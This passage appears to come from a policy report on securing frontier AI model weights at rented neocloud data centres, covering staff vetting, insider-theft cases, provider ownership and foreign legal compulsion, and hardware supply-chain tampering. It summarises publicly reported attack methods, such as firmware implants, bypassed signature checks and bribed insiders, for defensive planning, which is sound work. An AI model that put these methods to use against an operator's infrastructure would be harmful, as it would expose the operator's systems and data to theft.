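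European rules are stricter about collecting the information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer may process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because someone who needs the job can't freely refuse. The regulation also gives special protection to information about health and political opinions. Much of the rest depends on national law, so a provider with sites in several countries may not be able to use one form for everyone. In the UK, which has its own version of these rules, any employer can ask an applicant for a basic check that shows unspent convictions.

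EU rules adopted in 2024 under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive also require cloud and data-centre companies to check the backgrounds of staff and, where applicable, direct suppliers. The checks are required as far as feasible, where a person's role makes them necessary. A neocloud in the EU therefore has a legal reason to vet the technicians who work on a lab's cluster, although the rules don't authorise anything like a full SF-86.

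### What a government clearance adds

Government investigators can consult records that no employer can see. Lying to them on the SF-86 is a crime, whereas someone who lies on a private form usually just loses the job. The government can also compare an applicant's contacts with what its intelligence services know about foreign spies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI developers lack access to this kind of classified threat intelligence. Commercial neoclouds normally lack it too.

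A lab or neocloud can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. In a separate report on personnel vetting, RAND explains that a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the applicant's official duties must require access to classified information. Commercial model weights aren't classified, so repairing the servers that hold them doesn't qualify someone for a clearance. The draft SL5 Standard suggests three ways around this: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or a new law.

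*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where companies need government help. The agenda draws on more than 20 leaders and experts. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security services to labs. They disclose this as a conflict of interest, but the services they list do not include clearances.

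Security clearance checks are stricter than any a neocloud could run, and they still miss some spies. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both passed them. Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow while working for the FBI. RAND cites Montes as someone recruited for her political views and Hanssen as someone who claimed to have spied for money.

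### How insiders got into technology companies

North Korean remote workers show how a background check can fail at the first step. They apply under stolen American identities and have the employer send a laptop to an accomplice in the United States, who keeps it running so they can log in from abroad. Christina Chapman, who ran one of these laptop farms in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

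KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its AI team. He passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because it covered the real person whose identity he had stolen. KnowBe4 noticed when he began loading malware onto his new laptop, and said he had accessed none of its data. For a neocloud, the risk is mainly from platform engineers who work remotely. Technicians have to turn up in person, which makes a stolen identity harder to use. A provider could ask its engineers to appear in person too before giving them any access.

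The Google case is different because the employee was who he claimed to be. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes program, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took no weights, which are far too large to copy this way.

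A background check when Google hired Ding would probably not have revealed a theft he began years later. The draft SL5 Standard's third tier might have helped more, because it restricts second jobs and requires employees to report foreign contacts, though the reporting rule relies on employees being honest. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Biometric entry would make this much harder.

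*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes a case outside Google, in which Yahoo sued Qian Sang, an engineer it accused of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. Insiders like these already have legitimate logins and know the systems, so they can skip the hardest parts of an outside attack.

Criminals also recruit people who already have access. In 2020, a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malware, as much as the entire budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and the man pleaded guilty. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customers' data and had then demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused to pay and dismissed the people involved.

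The Tesla employee's report was more useful than any background check, which supports RAND's advice to give staff an easy way to raise concerns. A site owner's electrician also needs an easy way to do this, including a number to call at the lab. But people recruited by an attacker may not realise what they are doing. RAND gives the example of someone who accepts money to "try out this great new demo product". That person would have no reason to report it.

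### Does cutting access do more than vetting?

Suppose 500 people can reach the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or helping someone else do so. The table shows the chance that at least one of them does it within a year. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rate.

| People with access | Ordinary checks | Vetting that halves each person's risk |
|---|---|---|
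| 500 | 39% | 22% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% |

Cutting the group from 500 people to 50 helps far more than halving the risk each person poses. It also makes good vetting cheaper, because interviews and repeated checks cost a tenth as much.

The calculation understates the risk from states. A disgruntled employee acts for personal reasons, so having fewer employees reduces the risk. But a state that wants the weights can identify the remaining 50 people and put more pressure on each of them. It can also use agents it trained long before choosing the target. To defend against a state, the lab also needs rules that force a spy to recruit a second person, and it has to protect the few people who matter most.

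RAND calls reducing access to weights critical at SL3, though its experts disagreed about how far to go. Safer interfaces make drastic cuts less necessary, because people who can use the weights but not copy them are much less dangerous. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted also seem to favor technical protections. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth, while vetting did not make the top ten.

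### What this demands of repairs and support

At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 50 unplanned interruptions a day. If a quarter of these needed someone at the machine, that would mean about 12 visits a day.

At two hours per visit, one pair of technicians would be busy around the clock, so the provider would want two pairs on duty. Covering each of those four positions at all hours takes about five people, which makes a crew of roughly 20. A neocloud could vet 20 people thoroughly. But if they could all copy the weights, they would use up RAND's SL3 allowance of 20 people, leaving none for the lab.

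The crew therefore has to work without being able to read any data. Technicians can replace a whole server instead of diagnosing it in place. The lab first removes the server from the training job and withdraws its keys. The provider then cuts the power, which clears the memory and leaves only encrypted data on the drives. Another team can then repair the server in a separate room. Before it returns, the lab has to check its firmware and hardware, because a dishonest technician could have tampered with them.

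Waiting for the vetted crew reduces the cluster's capacity only slightly if the provider keeps enough spares. With 12 visits a day and a full day's delay for each, about 12 eight-GPU servers would be out of use at any time, or 0.1% of the cluster. If each fault took a 72-GPU rack out of service, the loss would be about 0.9%. Both losses are far smaller than the 11–13% slowdown that researchers measured for confidential computing on a single server.

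Remote support is harder to limit because unusual faults often need a specialist. The specialist can guide a vetted technician over the phone, or examine a diagnostic file after the lab has checked that it contains no weights. This is slower than giving the server maker a login, and some faults will take days longer to fix. A provider that promises a 15-minute response would have to define what its engineers may do in that time.

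Guards, electricians and builders mostly don't need to be near the servers. The provider can keep construction behind a solid wall and open a new hall to the lab only after a search for hidden devices. Emergencies are an exception, since nobody can vet a fire crew when it arrives. The lab can prepare a procedure for shutting down the affected servers and withdrawing their keys before anyone enters, then inspecting the hall before training resumes.

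## Does it matter who owns the provider and where its engineers work?

Vetting can show that a technician is honest, but even an honest technician may have to obey the provider's owner or a court. Calling a provider "foreign" or "American" doesn't distinguish between three risks that a lab has to check in different ways.

| Risk | What could happen | What the lab should check |
|---|---|---|
| An owner directs the company | A controlling shareholder has managers give someone access to the cluster | Votes, board seats and large debts |
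| A state compels the company by law | A court secretly orders the provider to copy a customer's files | Where the provider is based, does business and keeps its servers |
| A state pressures individuals | Officials threaten an administrator or the administrator's family | Where people with access live and travel |

According to The Washington Post, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow in September 2021 and threatened her with prison unless the company removed an opposition voting app within 24 hours. Google and Apple both removed it. The same threat could work on an administrator who can restart a training server.

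The people who maintain a cluster may live far from it. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American escorts entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to judge them. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. Because the provider was American, a check of its ownership would not have revealed the problem.

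### Five providers compared

The table covers existing and planned clusters. The rows for Nscale, Fluidstack and Core42 are less certain because these companies are private and publish less than the two publicly traded ones.

| Provider | Legal home | Owners | Where its people work | Where its clusters are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Delaware, US | The founders hold most of the votes | Mostly the US, with staff in 19 other countries | US, Canada and Europe |
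| Nebius | Netherlands | Listed; founder Arkady Volozh has shares with extra votes | Research hubs in Europe, North America and Israel | US, Finland, France, Iceland and UK, among others |
| Nscale | UK | Investors include Norway's Aker, and Nvidia | Headquarters in London | Norway, UK, Portugal and US |
| Fluidstack | Founded in the UK, now run from New York | Founders and private investors | US and UK | Mainly the US |
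| Core42 | United Arab Emirates (UAE) | G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group | Headquarters in Abu Dhabi | UAE, US and France |

**CoreWeave** has the clearest public record. Its April 2026 *Proxy Statement* describes a Delaware corporation with two main classes of shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one, so someone who bought every Class A share would still have only about 31% of the votes. The *Proxy Statement* reports that chief executive Michael Intrator has 38.7% of the votes and that all officers and directors together have 72.3%.

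The largest outside holders are the investment firm Magnetar, Nvidia and the trading firm Jane Street, all based in the US. None has more than 5.4% of the votes. Their stakes can change quickly. Magnetar had 17.1% of the Class A shares in mid-April, but Magnetar Financial's *Insider filing report for Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) gives 14.9% for 5 May.

Lenders can matter too. One CoreWeave subsidiary had borrowed $5 billion by the end of 2025 under a loan agreement led by Blackstone and Magnetar. The collateral includes nearly all of the subsidiary's assets and all of its shares. If the subsidiary defaulted, the lenders could end up controlling the company that owns the GPUs, so a lab should ask whether its contract would keep the same security rules after such a takeover.

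CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, including 222 who work in 19 countries outside the US. CoreWeave's data centres are in only six countries, including the US, so it has staff in at least 14 countries where it has no data centre. Many of them may work in sales or on software unrelated to a lab's cluster. The company advertises "rigorous standards around background checks", but a lab would still need to know which of these employees can reach the management plane.

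**Nebius** used to be Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's largest search engine. In 2024 it sold its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors and changed its name. Nebius reported that it had switched its accounts from roubles to dollars, and it says it rebuilt its cloud platform from scratch before the October 2024 launch. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, publicly called Russia's invasion of Ukraine "barbaric" in August 2023, and the EU removed him from its sanctions list in March 2024.

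There is no public evidence that Russia has influenced Nebius since the sale. The sale ended the Russian business's corporate ties to Nebius, but individual employees may still have relatives in Russia. The same is true of Russian-born engineers at CoreWeave or at the lab itself. A lab should ask every provider the same questions about access and travel, and not treat nationality as evidence of disloyalty.

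Nebius (2025) lists research hubs in Europe, North America and Israel. Nebius' *2025 Sustainability Report* mentions sites in Finland, France, Iceland and the UK, but much of the company's planned growth is in the US. Nebius (2026) announced land and up to 1.2 gigawatts of power for a site in Pennsylvania. The company has also broken ground on a gigawatt-scale site in Missouri and plans a new 310-megawatt site in Finland. A lab that rents from Nebius could therefore fall under US or Finnish law, depending on which site it uses.

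Nscale presents itself as a European provider for customers who want their data under local control. Aker, its Norwegian investor, is also its partner on a large site in northern Norway. Fluidstack began in Oxford but now builds mainly in the US. British companies must list in a public register anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, so a lab can check some of the owners of both. It should also find out which legal entity will sign the contract, because that entity may not be the one in the register.

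**Core42**, which is part of G42, is the clearest case of a provider with close links to a state. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42's investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat. In response to American concerns about its links to China, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment. The Microsoft deal came with a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

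Core42, which is owned by an Emirati group, also rents space in New York State, on the TeraWulf site that hosts Fluidstack. American police and courts have authority over that building. The owner in Abu Dhabi could still give orders to Core42's administrators, but the UAE could not simply send officers to seize a server.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a warrant for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. The law can also apply to foreign providers that do enough business in the US. An American warrant can therefore cover data on a CoreWeave cluster in Finland as well as one in Texas, and it might also cover data on a cluster rented from a foreign provider such as Nebius.

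The act supports criminal investigations, and prosecutors normally need a warrant from a judge to get a customer's files. The Justice Department also advises prosecutors to ask a business customer for its data directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. The act doesn't require providers to decrypt anything. A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets American intelligence agencies make companies help with surveillance.

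Other countries have comparable laws:

- **UK:** The Investigatory Powers Act lets the government order communications companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. The company usually can't reveal the order. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in 2025 after the press reported such an order.
- **EU:** Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence, wherever the provider stores it.
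- **China:** The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data when that access would break EU or national law. Most model weights would count as non-personal data. An American warrant for a checkpoint in Finland could therefore leave the provider with conflicting duties. A lab should make the provider promise to challenge such orders and to notify the lab whenever the law permits.

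A US warrant is probably a minor threat to an American lab's weights, since the same court could order the lab itself to produce them. Foreign laws matter more because they give another state a way to obtain the weights without hacking or bribery.

### How the FOCI test deals with owners

The US government has a well-developed process for checking companies for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before it clears them for classified work. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm the classified work. The factors officials consider include foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, foreign directors, income from abroad and debts to foreign lenders.

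If they find foreign influence, the company may be able to limit it. The remedies get stricter as the foreign owner's power grows.

| Remedy | When it applies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor has a small stake and can't choose a director | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified matters |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a board seat but doesn't control the company | Approved American directors oversee security |
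| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | The owner keeps a voice in the business but can't reach protected information; the most sensitive work may need extra approval |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company, and the work needs greater separation | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company largely without the owner |

On this scale, officials would have few questions about CoreWeave's largest disclosed shareholders, but they would also look at its lenders and the investors in the funds that own its shares. An American subsidiary of Nebius or Nscale would probably need at least a special security agreement. A Core42 subsidiary would be a natural candidate for a proxy agreement because its parent has links to a government.

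The test doesn't normally apply to a commercial training run, but a lab can copy parts of it. It could require a foreign-owned neocloud to run the cluster through a separate subsidiary, whose independent directors must approve any change in who has access. RAND asks labs to vet their own investors at SL4, and it would be sensible for a lab that rents to vet the provider's investors too. But even a proxy agreement mainly addresses ownership, and it can't stop a foreign state from threatening an engineer's parents.

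### What investment reviews can catch

A lab can also benefit from government reviews of foreign investments in companies. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews these deals and some property purchases, and it can impose conditions or recommend that the president block a deal. In May 2024, President Biden ordered the Chinese-controlled company MineOne to sell a bitcoin mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. MineOne had not told the committee that it bought the land in 2022, and the committee began to investigate after a tip from the public.

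The UK requires buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. The resulting reviews help when a provider changes hands, but they don't involve regular checks on where its engineers log in from or who holds its debt. A lab therefore needs its own right to be told about a sale, a large new investor or a refinancing, and to leave the provider if it can't accept the result.

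### What the US demands in return for chips

Foreign data centres depend on American chips, so the US can attach security conditions to export licences. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but generally not to close allies such as Finland, Norway and the UK. A site in Abu Dhabi may therefore face stricter American conditions than one in Finland, where a lab would have to set its own security requirements.

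In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, set security requirements for large data centres, and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May and turned to individual licences and agreements with governments. In November, the Commerce Department authorised both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department required "rigorous security and reporting" but did not publish the full terms.

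In 2024 the department created an export programme for trusted data centres, which illustrates what such terms can cover. Applicants have to describe their physical and network security, customers and suppliers, and the host government has to accept American inspections. Policy has changed repeatedly since then, so a lab should ask to see the licence conditions for the site it wants to rent.

These conditions mostly aim to keep chips away from China and other restricted users. The guards and access records they require may also help a tenant, but a provider could account for every chip and still let its own government read a customer's weights. That government's desire for more American chips may be a stronger protection, because stealing from an American lab could put future deliveries at risk. This protection is weaker if the government values one model more than those deliveries.

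### What changes if only the lab has the keys?

If the lab encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys in its home country, a provider under a foreign court order can hand over only unreadable files. The foreign state would have to get the keys from the lab, which may have no offices or staff within that state's reach. The lab should avoid giving a copy of the keys to an employee at the foreign site, because that person could face the same pressure as the provider's staff.

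Keys help less during training. A state that can order a provider to hand over files may also be able to order it to install altered firmware or let officers attach a device, and confidential computing can't yet protect against either on a large cluster. Unplugging the servers to seize them clears the weights from memory, so officers who have the provider's cooperation would do better to copy the weights while the machines are running.

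Keys also can't prevent a lab from losing its cluster. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. A lab could similarly lose its cluster if its provider's owner were sanctioned, or if a host government cut the power during a dispute. The lab therefore needs a recent encrypted checkpoint in another country and enough computing capacity there to continue training.

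### Can a foreign site reach SL4?

One view is that foreign hosting is acceptable under strict conditions. The American government and several large companies already act on a version of it. In 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and G42 announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, with support from both governments. Supporters argue that the US doesn't have enough power for all the data centres its companies want, and that turning partners away would push them towards Chinese suppliers. A lab taking this view could require:

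- control of the keys, the startup software and the cap on outbound traffic;
- administrators who work only from approved countries, with the lab approving every session;
- its own staff on site at all times, with authority to shut the cluster down;
- an agreement in which the host government promises not to seize equipment or compel access.

It could also keep its most capable models at home and use the foreign site for less sensitive work. That would reduce the potential loss without relying on the host's promises.

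The opposing view is that hosting abroad rules out SL4 and above. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that putting frontier clusters in Gulf monarchies would let those states steal the weights or seize the site. His investment fund has since bought shares in American data-centre companies, which gives him a financial interest in the debate, but the argument doesn't depend on him. SL4 should stop most standard state operations, and a host state has advantages that other states lack. Its officers can enter the building legally, question the staff and order everyone to keep quiet.

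The US embassy in Moscow is an extreme example of spying by a host. Soviet workers built listening devices into its structure, even though American security officers were present for much of the construction. The Americans had to replace the top floors before they could use the building for sensitive work.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether to count the host government as an attacker. If a lab in Norway wants protection from China and Russia but trusts the Norwegian government, being in Norway doesn't by itself rule out SL4. If the lab also wants to keep the Norwegian government out, SL4 is probably impossible during a large training run until chips can protect the weights from someone who controls the building. American sites have the same weakness against the US government. American labs rarely count their own government as an attacker, but a British or French lab renting in Texas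 might.

SL5 is more demanding because it also depends on who builds the site. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. ICD 705 allows such rooms abroad but sets stricter rules for them, including rules on who may build them. A neocloud that leases a finished building from a foreign owner would struggle to prove that the people who built it met those rules.

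## Can the hardware be trusted when it arrives?

A lab has to rely on the people who built its servers as well as those who built the data centre. With good checks, it can confirm that a server contains the parts it ordered and runs firmware signed by the manufacturers. These checks should stop most criminals and catch some state operations against single shipments. They can't rule out a weakness that a state planted in a chip at the factory, and a lab with its own data centres has the same problem.

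### Where someone could alter a server

A company such as Nvidia designs the GPU, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes it. Other factories solder it onto boards along with hundreds of smaller parts and load the first firmware. A server maker assembles the boards into servers and racks, a freight company delivers them, and technicians at the site connect them.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Machines affected |
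|---|---|---|
| Chip design and fabrication | Circuits, built-in keys and permanent startup code | Possibly every chip of that model |
| Board assembly | Components on the board and the first firmware | A production batch |
| Server and rack integration | Firmware on controllers, network cards and switches | One customer's order |
| Shipping and storage | Anything that a person with tools can reach in a few hours | A pallet or a truckload |
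| Installation and repair | Cables, settings and replacement parts | One server at a time |

An attacker at the foundry could reach the most machines but would struggle to choose the victim, while someone who intercepts a delivery truck can choose the victim but has less time to tamper with the hardware. Intel's *The Next Security Frontier* notes that a factory fire or a pandemic may force server makers to substitute parts, so an unfamiliar component on a board may have a harmless explanation.

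Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, points out that one AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. The management controller is probably the best target because it can change other firmware and works even when the server is switched off. Many server makers use controller software from the same company, AMI. In 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this software, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an intruder bypass the login. Cyber Security News reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. A server may therefore be easy to alter on its first day even if it arrives as its manufacturer intended.

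Altered network cards and switches could copy weights as GPUs exchange them. An attacker could also use power and cooling controllers, which don't handle weights, to shut down racks or enter the management network. RAND cites the breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers got in through its heating and cooling systems and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers.

### Documented cases of tampering

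The best-documented interceptions are American, partly because of leaks. In a 2010 document that Edward Snowden leaked, a manager at the US National Security Agency described how staff diverted servers and routers bound for foreign targets, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. An agency catalogue that Der Spiegel published in 2013 listed implants for the startup firmware of Dell and HP servers.

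In August 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China. In at least one case, the trackers were inside the servers. They only revealed where the machines went, but whoever installed them could presumably have installed a more harmful device.

Criminals can reach shipments too. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes gangs that hijack AI hardware and sell it abroad. These gangs aim to steal the hardware, so their hijackings are evidence of weak transport security, not of implants.

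Attackers have also hidden malware in management controllers. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which infected the controllers of HP servers and wiped the servers' drives. It also blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had succeeded. Nobody has shown that the servers arrived infected, and the attackers may have broken in over a network.

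A state can also become the supplier. RAND's examples include Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought and used to read dozens of countries' messages for decades. In 2024, Israel used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives inside. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm.

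The most famous alleged case of server tampering may never have happened. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro motherboards, which reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards and found nothing. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

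Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, but such an attack is feasible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip into a Cisco firewall and used it to gain control of the device, with equipment that cost less than $200.

There is no confirmed public case of someone altering an AI server to steal weights. This is weak reassurance, because the leaked American operations went on for years before outsiders learned of them.

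### What each check can miss

The most common protection is signed firmware, which the hardware accepts only with a valid signature from the manufacturer. A hardware root of trust extends this check to startup. It is a small circuit with code that nobody can change after manufacture, and it checks the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next. NIST's 2018 *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* also recommend a way to detect corrupted firmware and restore a good copy.

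Component certificates help buyers detect swapped parts. The server maker records the parts' serial numbers at the factory, signs the list and ties it to a security chip in the server. When the server arrives, the buyer's software compares the installed parts with the list, and the buyer compares the list with the order.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Versions that an outsider has changed | A stolen signing key, a faulty signature check, or a malicious version that the manufacturer signed |
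| Hardware root of trust | Altered startup firmware | Tampering with the root of trust itself, and components it doesn't cover |
| Component certificates | Swapped or missing parts | Added devices that don't identify themselves, and parts altered before the factory signed the list |
| X-ray and electrical tests | Extra components and many counterfeits | Altered firmware and tiny changes inside a chip |
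| Tamper-evident packaging | Careless opening in transit | Skilled resealing, and anything done before packing |
| Restricted supplier lists | Unknown brokers and sellers of counterfeits | A trusted supplier that a state controls or has infiltrated |

Signature checks have failed in practice. In September 2025, the security company Binarly described two ways to get malicious firmware past the checks on some Supermicro management controllers. One of them bypassed a fix Supermicro had released earlier that year. The attacker needed administrator access to the controller, which someone with the server on a workbench might well be able to get. Firmware-signing keys can also leak. In 2023, extortionists published keys they had stolen from the computer maker MSI.

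Changes inside chips are much harder to find. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared microscope images of four chips with design files that contained 40 deliberate differences. They found 37 of the differences, and the three they missed were all on the most modern chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. Current GPUs have far smaller features. This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can't use it on the GPUs that will train the model.

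This leaves the buyer with sampling, which is likely to catch widespread tampering but miss a targeted attack. Suppose a provider buys 100,000 GPUs and tests 1,000 of them with a method that never misses an alteration. If an attacker altered 1,000 GPUs, the provider will almost certainly find at least one. The chance falls to 63% if the attacker altered 100, and to 8% if the attacker altered only the eight in a single server.

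One tampered server may be enough to expose the model's weights, because training often sends each GPU the parts of the model stored on other GPUs. A provider should therefore run cheap electronic checks on every machine and X-ray only a sample.

A cap on outbound traffic would slow an undetected implant that tried to send out the weights, but it would not stop one from sending out a checkpoint key, which is only 32 bytes long. To recover the weights, the thief would also need a copy of the encrypted checkpoint.

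### What RAND and the draft SL5 Standard ask

At SL1, RAND requires modern devices with a root of trust. At SL3, an organisation must buy all its work devices, including servers and peripherals, from suppliers it has reviewed. RAND advises avoiding companies "with allegations of espionage or undermining security". Read literally, this advice could exclude Supermicro because of an unproven report. A lab would do better to ask what evidence supports an allegation and what the supplier has changed since.

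SL4 requires much more. The source code of all hardware must be audited and confirmed secure, and each device must pass an automatic check before it can join the network. Network cards and GPUs were a particularly large gap when RAND wrote its list in 2024. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, now offers a partial solution through a programme in which approved outside firms review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report on the version they examined. A neocloud could refuse to buy components without such a report, although a firmware review reveals little about the circuits underneath.

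At SL5, RAND calls for hardware that the organisation has developed itself or that an extremely reliable source recommends and keeps vetting. It also calls for formal verification of the most critical components, which means a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such a proof is realistic for a small security chip but probably not for a whole GPU. It also can't show that the foundry made the chip correctly.

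A buyer negotiating with chip makers under the draft SL5 Standard has a deadline. Thiergart and colleagues say security features must be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends it to the foundry. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are already shipping, so a lab that wants more secure chips by 2028 or 2029 has to influence designs that engineers are probably working on now.

Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators for three things:

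- The server can't read the accelerator's protected memory.
- The accelerator produces valid cryptographic proof of its identity and firmware.
- It rejects unsigned firmware.

These tests show whether the security features work, but a chip with a hidden backdoor could pass all three because the backdoor could stay inactive until it received a particular signal. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask chip makers to protect against tampering during design and manufacture, and buyers to inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. If no available component is trustworthy enough, the buyer may have to develop its own.

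The draft also calls for lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, which CISA recommends as one tool among many to limit an organisation's exposure. Such lists conflict somewhat with the draft's goal of having several suppliers for each critical component. Very few companies make frontier GPUs, so a strict list might contain one manufacturer or none.

### What can a neocloud do when it buys at speed?

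Neoclouds compete to get new chips running quickly, but basic checks don't have to delay a whole cluster, because the provider can check each rack as it arrives.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,390 72-GPU Blackwell racks. Each rack has 27 trays that hold processors, GPUs or switches, for a total of about 37,500 trays. If an inspector needs half an hour to open a tray and compare it with reference photographs, the job takes about 18,750 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. Paying them would be a tiny expense for a cluster worth billions of dollars, but finding inspectors who can tell a spy chip from a legitimate substitute part may be harder.

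The provider should keep new machines on an isolated network until it has compared their component certificates with the order. It should also reinstall all the firmware, including on switches and on power and cooling controllers, from copies it obtained separately. Malware like iLOBleed can fake an update, so technicians should check a sample of machines by reading the memory chips directly. Eclypsium advertises automated checks of GPU servers before they enter service and between customers, but offers no independent test of how much tampering the checks find.

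Secondhand servers and servers redeployed from another customer need the same treatment, because a previous user may have altered their firmware. Eclypsium reports that the AI boom is expanding the secondhand market.

Spare parts can undo much of this work. In 2010, Dell warned customers that some replacement motherboards for its PowerEdge servers had arrived with malware in their management storage. At the earlier estimate of 12 repair visits a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,200 visits in a 100-day run, and many would bring in new parts. The provider has to check these parts as carefully as the original delivery, or an attacker can wait for a repair and get tampered hardware in that way.

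Together, these checks would probably satisfy SL3's hardware rules. They fall short of SL4, because a neocloud that buys standard servers can't audit code that the manufacturers keep secret.

### What if the lab specifies or buys the machines?

A lab can close some of these gaps by writing the hardware specification into its contract with the neocloud. It could forbid part substitutions it hasn't approved and have the factory leave out wireless hardware and unnecessary ports. It could also require component certificates for every server and send its own engineers to watch final assembly. For firmware, it can refer to NIST's guidelines instead of writing its own rules.

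Guarded transport from the factory would help more than seals. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found that a trained person could quickly defeat them with simple tools. Cisco responded to the American interceptions by sending some equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer, but this is less useful for thousands of racks, which are hard to hide.

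Some labs can buy the machines themselves. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Broadcom would sell Anthropic about 400,000 of Google's TPU chips in finished racks. Fluidstack, a neocloud, would install and test them at sites belonging to the former bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Cipher. A lab that buys this way deals directly with a company that helped design the chip, so it has a better chance of getting security features and firmware reviews. But if the neocloud also runs the acceptance tests, the lab still depends on it to report any problems. The lab should have its own staff run the tests, or at least choose the sample of machines and watch the testing.

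Buying directly also lets an attacker identify which shipment to intercept. A neocloud that orders for many customers can hide a lab's servers among everyone else's, especially if the lab picks its machines at random after delivery. An attacker who had altered one truckload would then succeed only if the lab happened to pick machines from it. Random selection costs almost nothing, but it only works if the neocloud has more machines than the lab needs, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who altered every chip at the foundry.

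## Can a converted cryptocurrency mine be made secure enough?

A former bitcoin mine can probably meet SL3's rules for buildings and, at considerable cost, SL4's. SL5 is realistic only for a building designed to meet it before construction starts. The most important factor is whether the neocloud moves into the old mining hall or into a new building next to it, as the land is rarely the obstacle.

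### Why neoclouds want old mines

Bitcoin miners earn money by running computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. This takes so much electricity that miners acquired sites with substations and the right to draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid. An AI data centre needs the same kind of connection, and getting a new one can take years.

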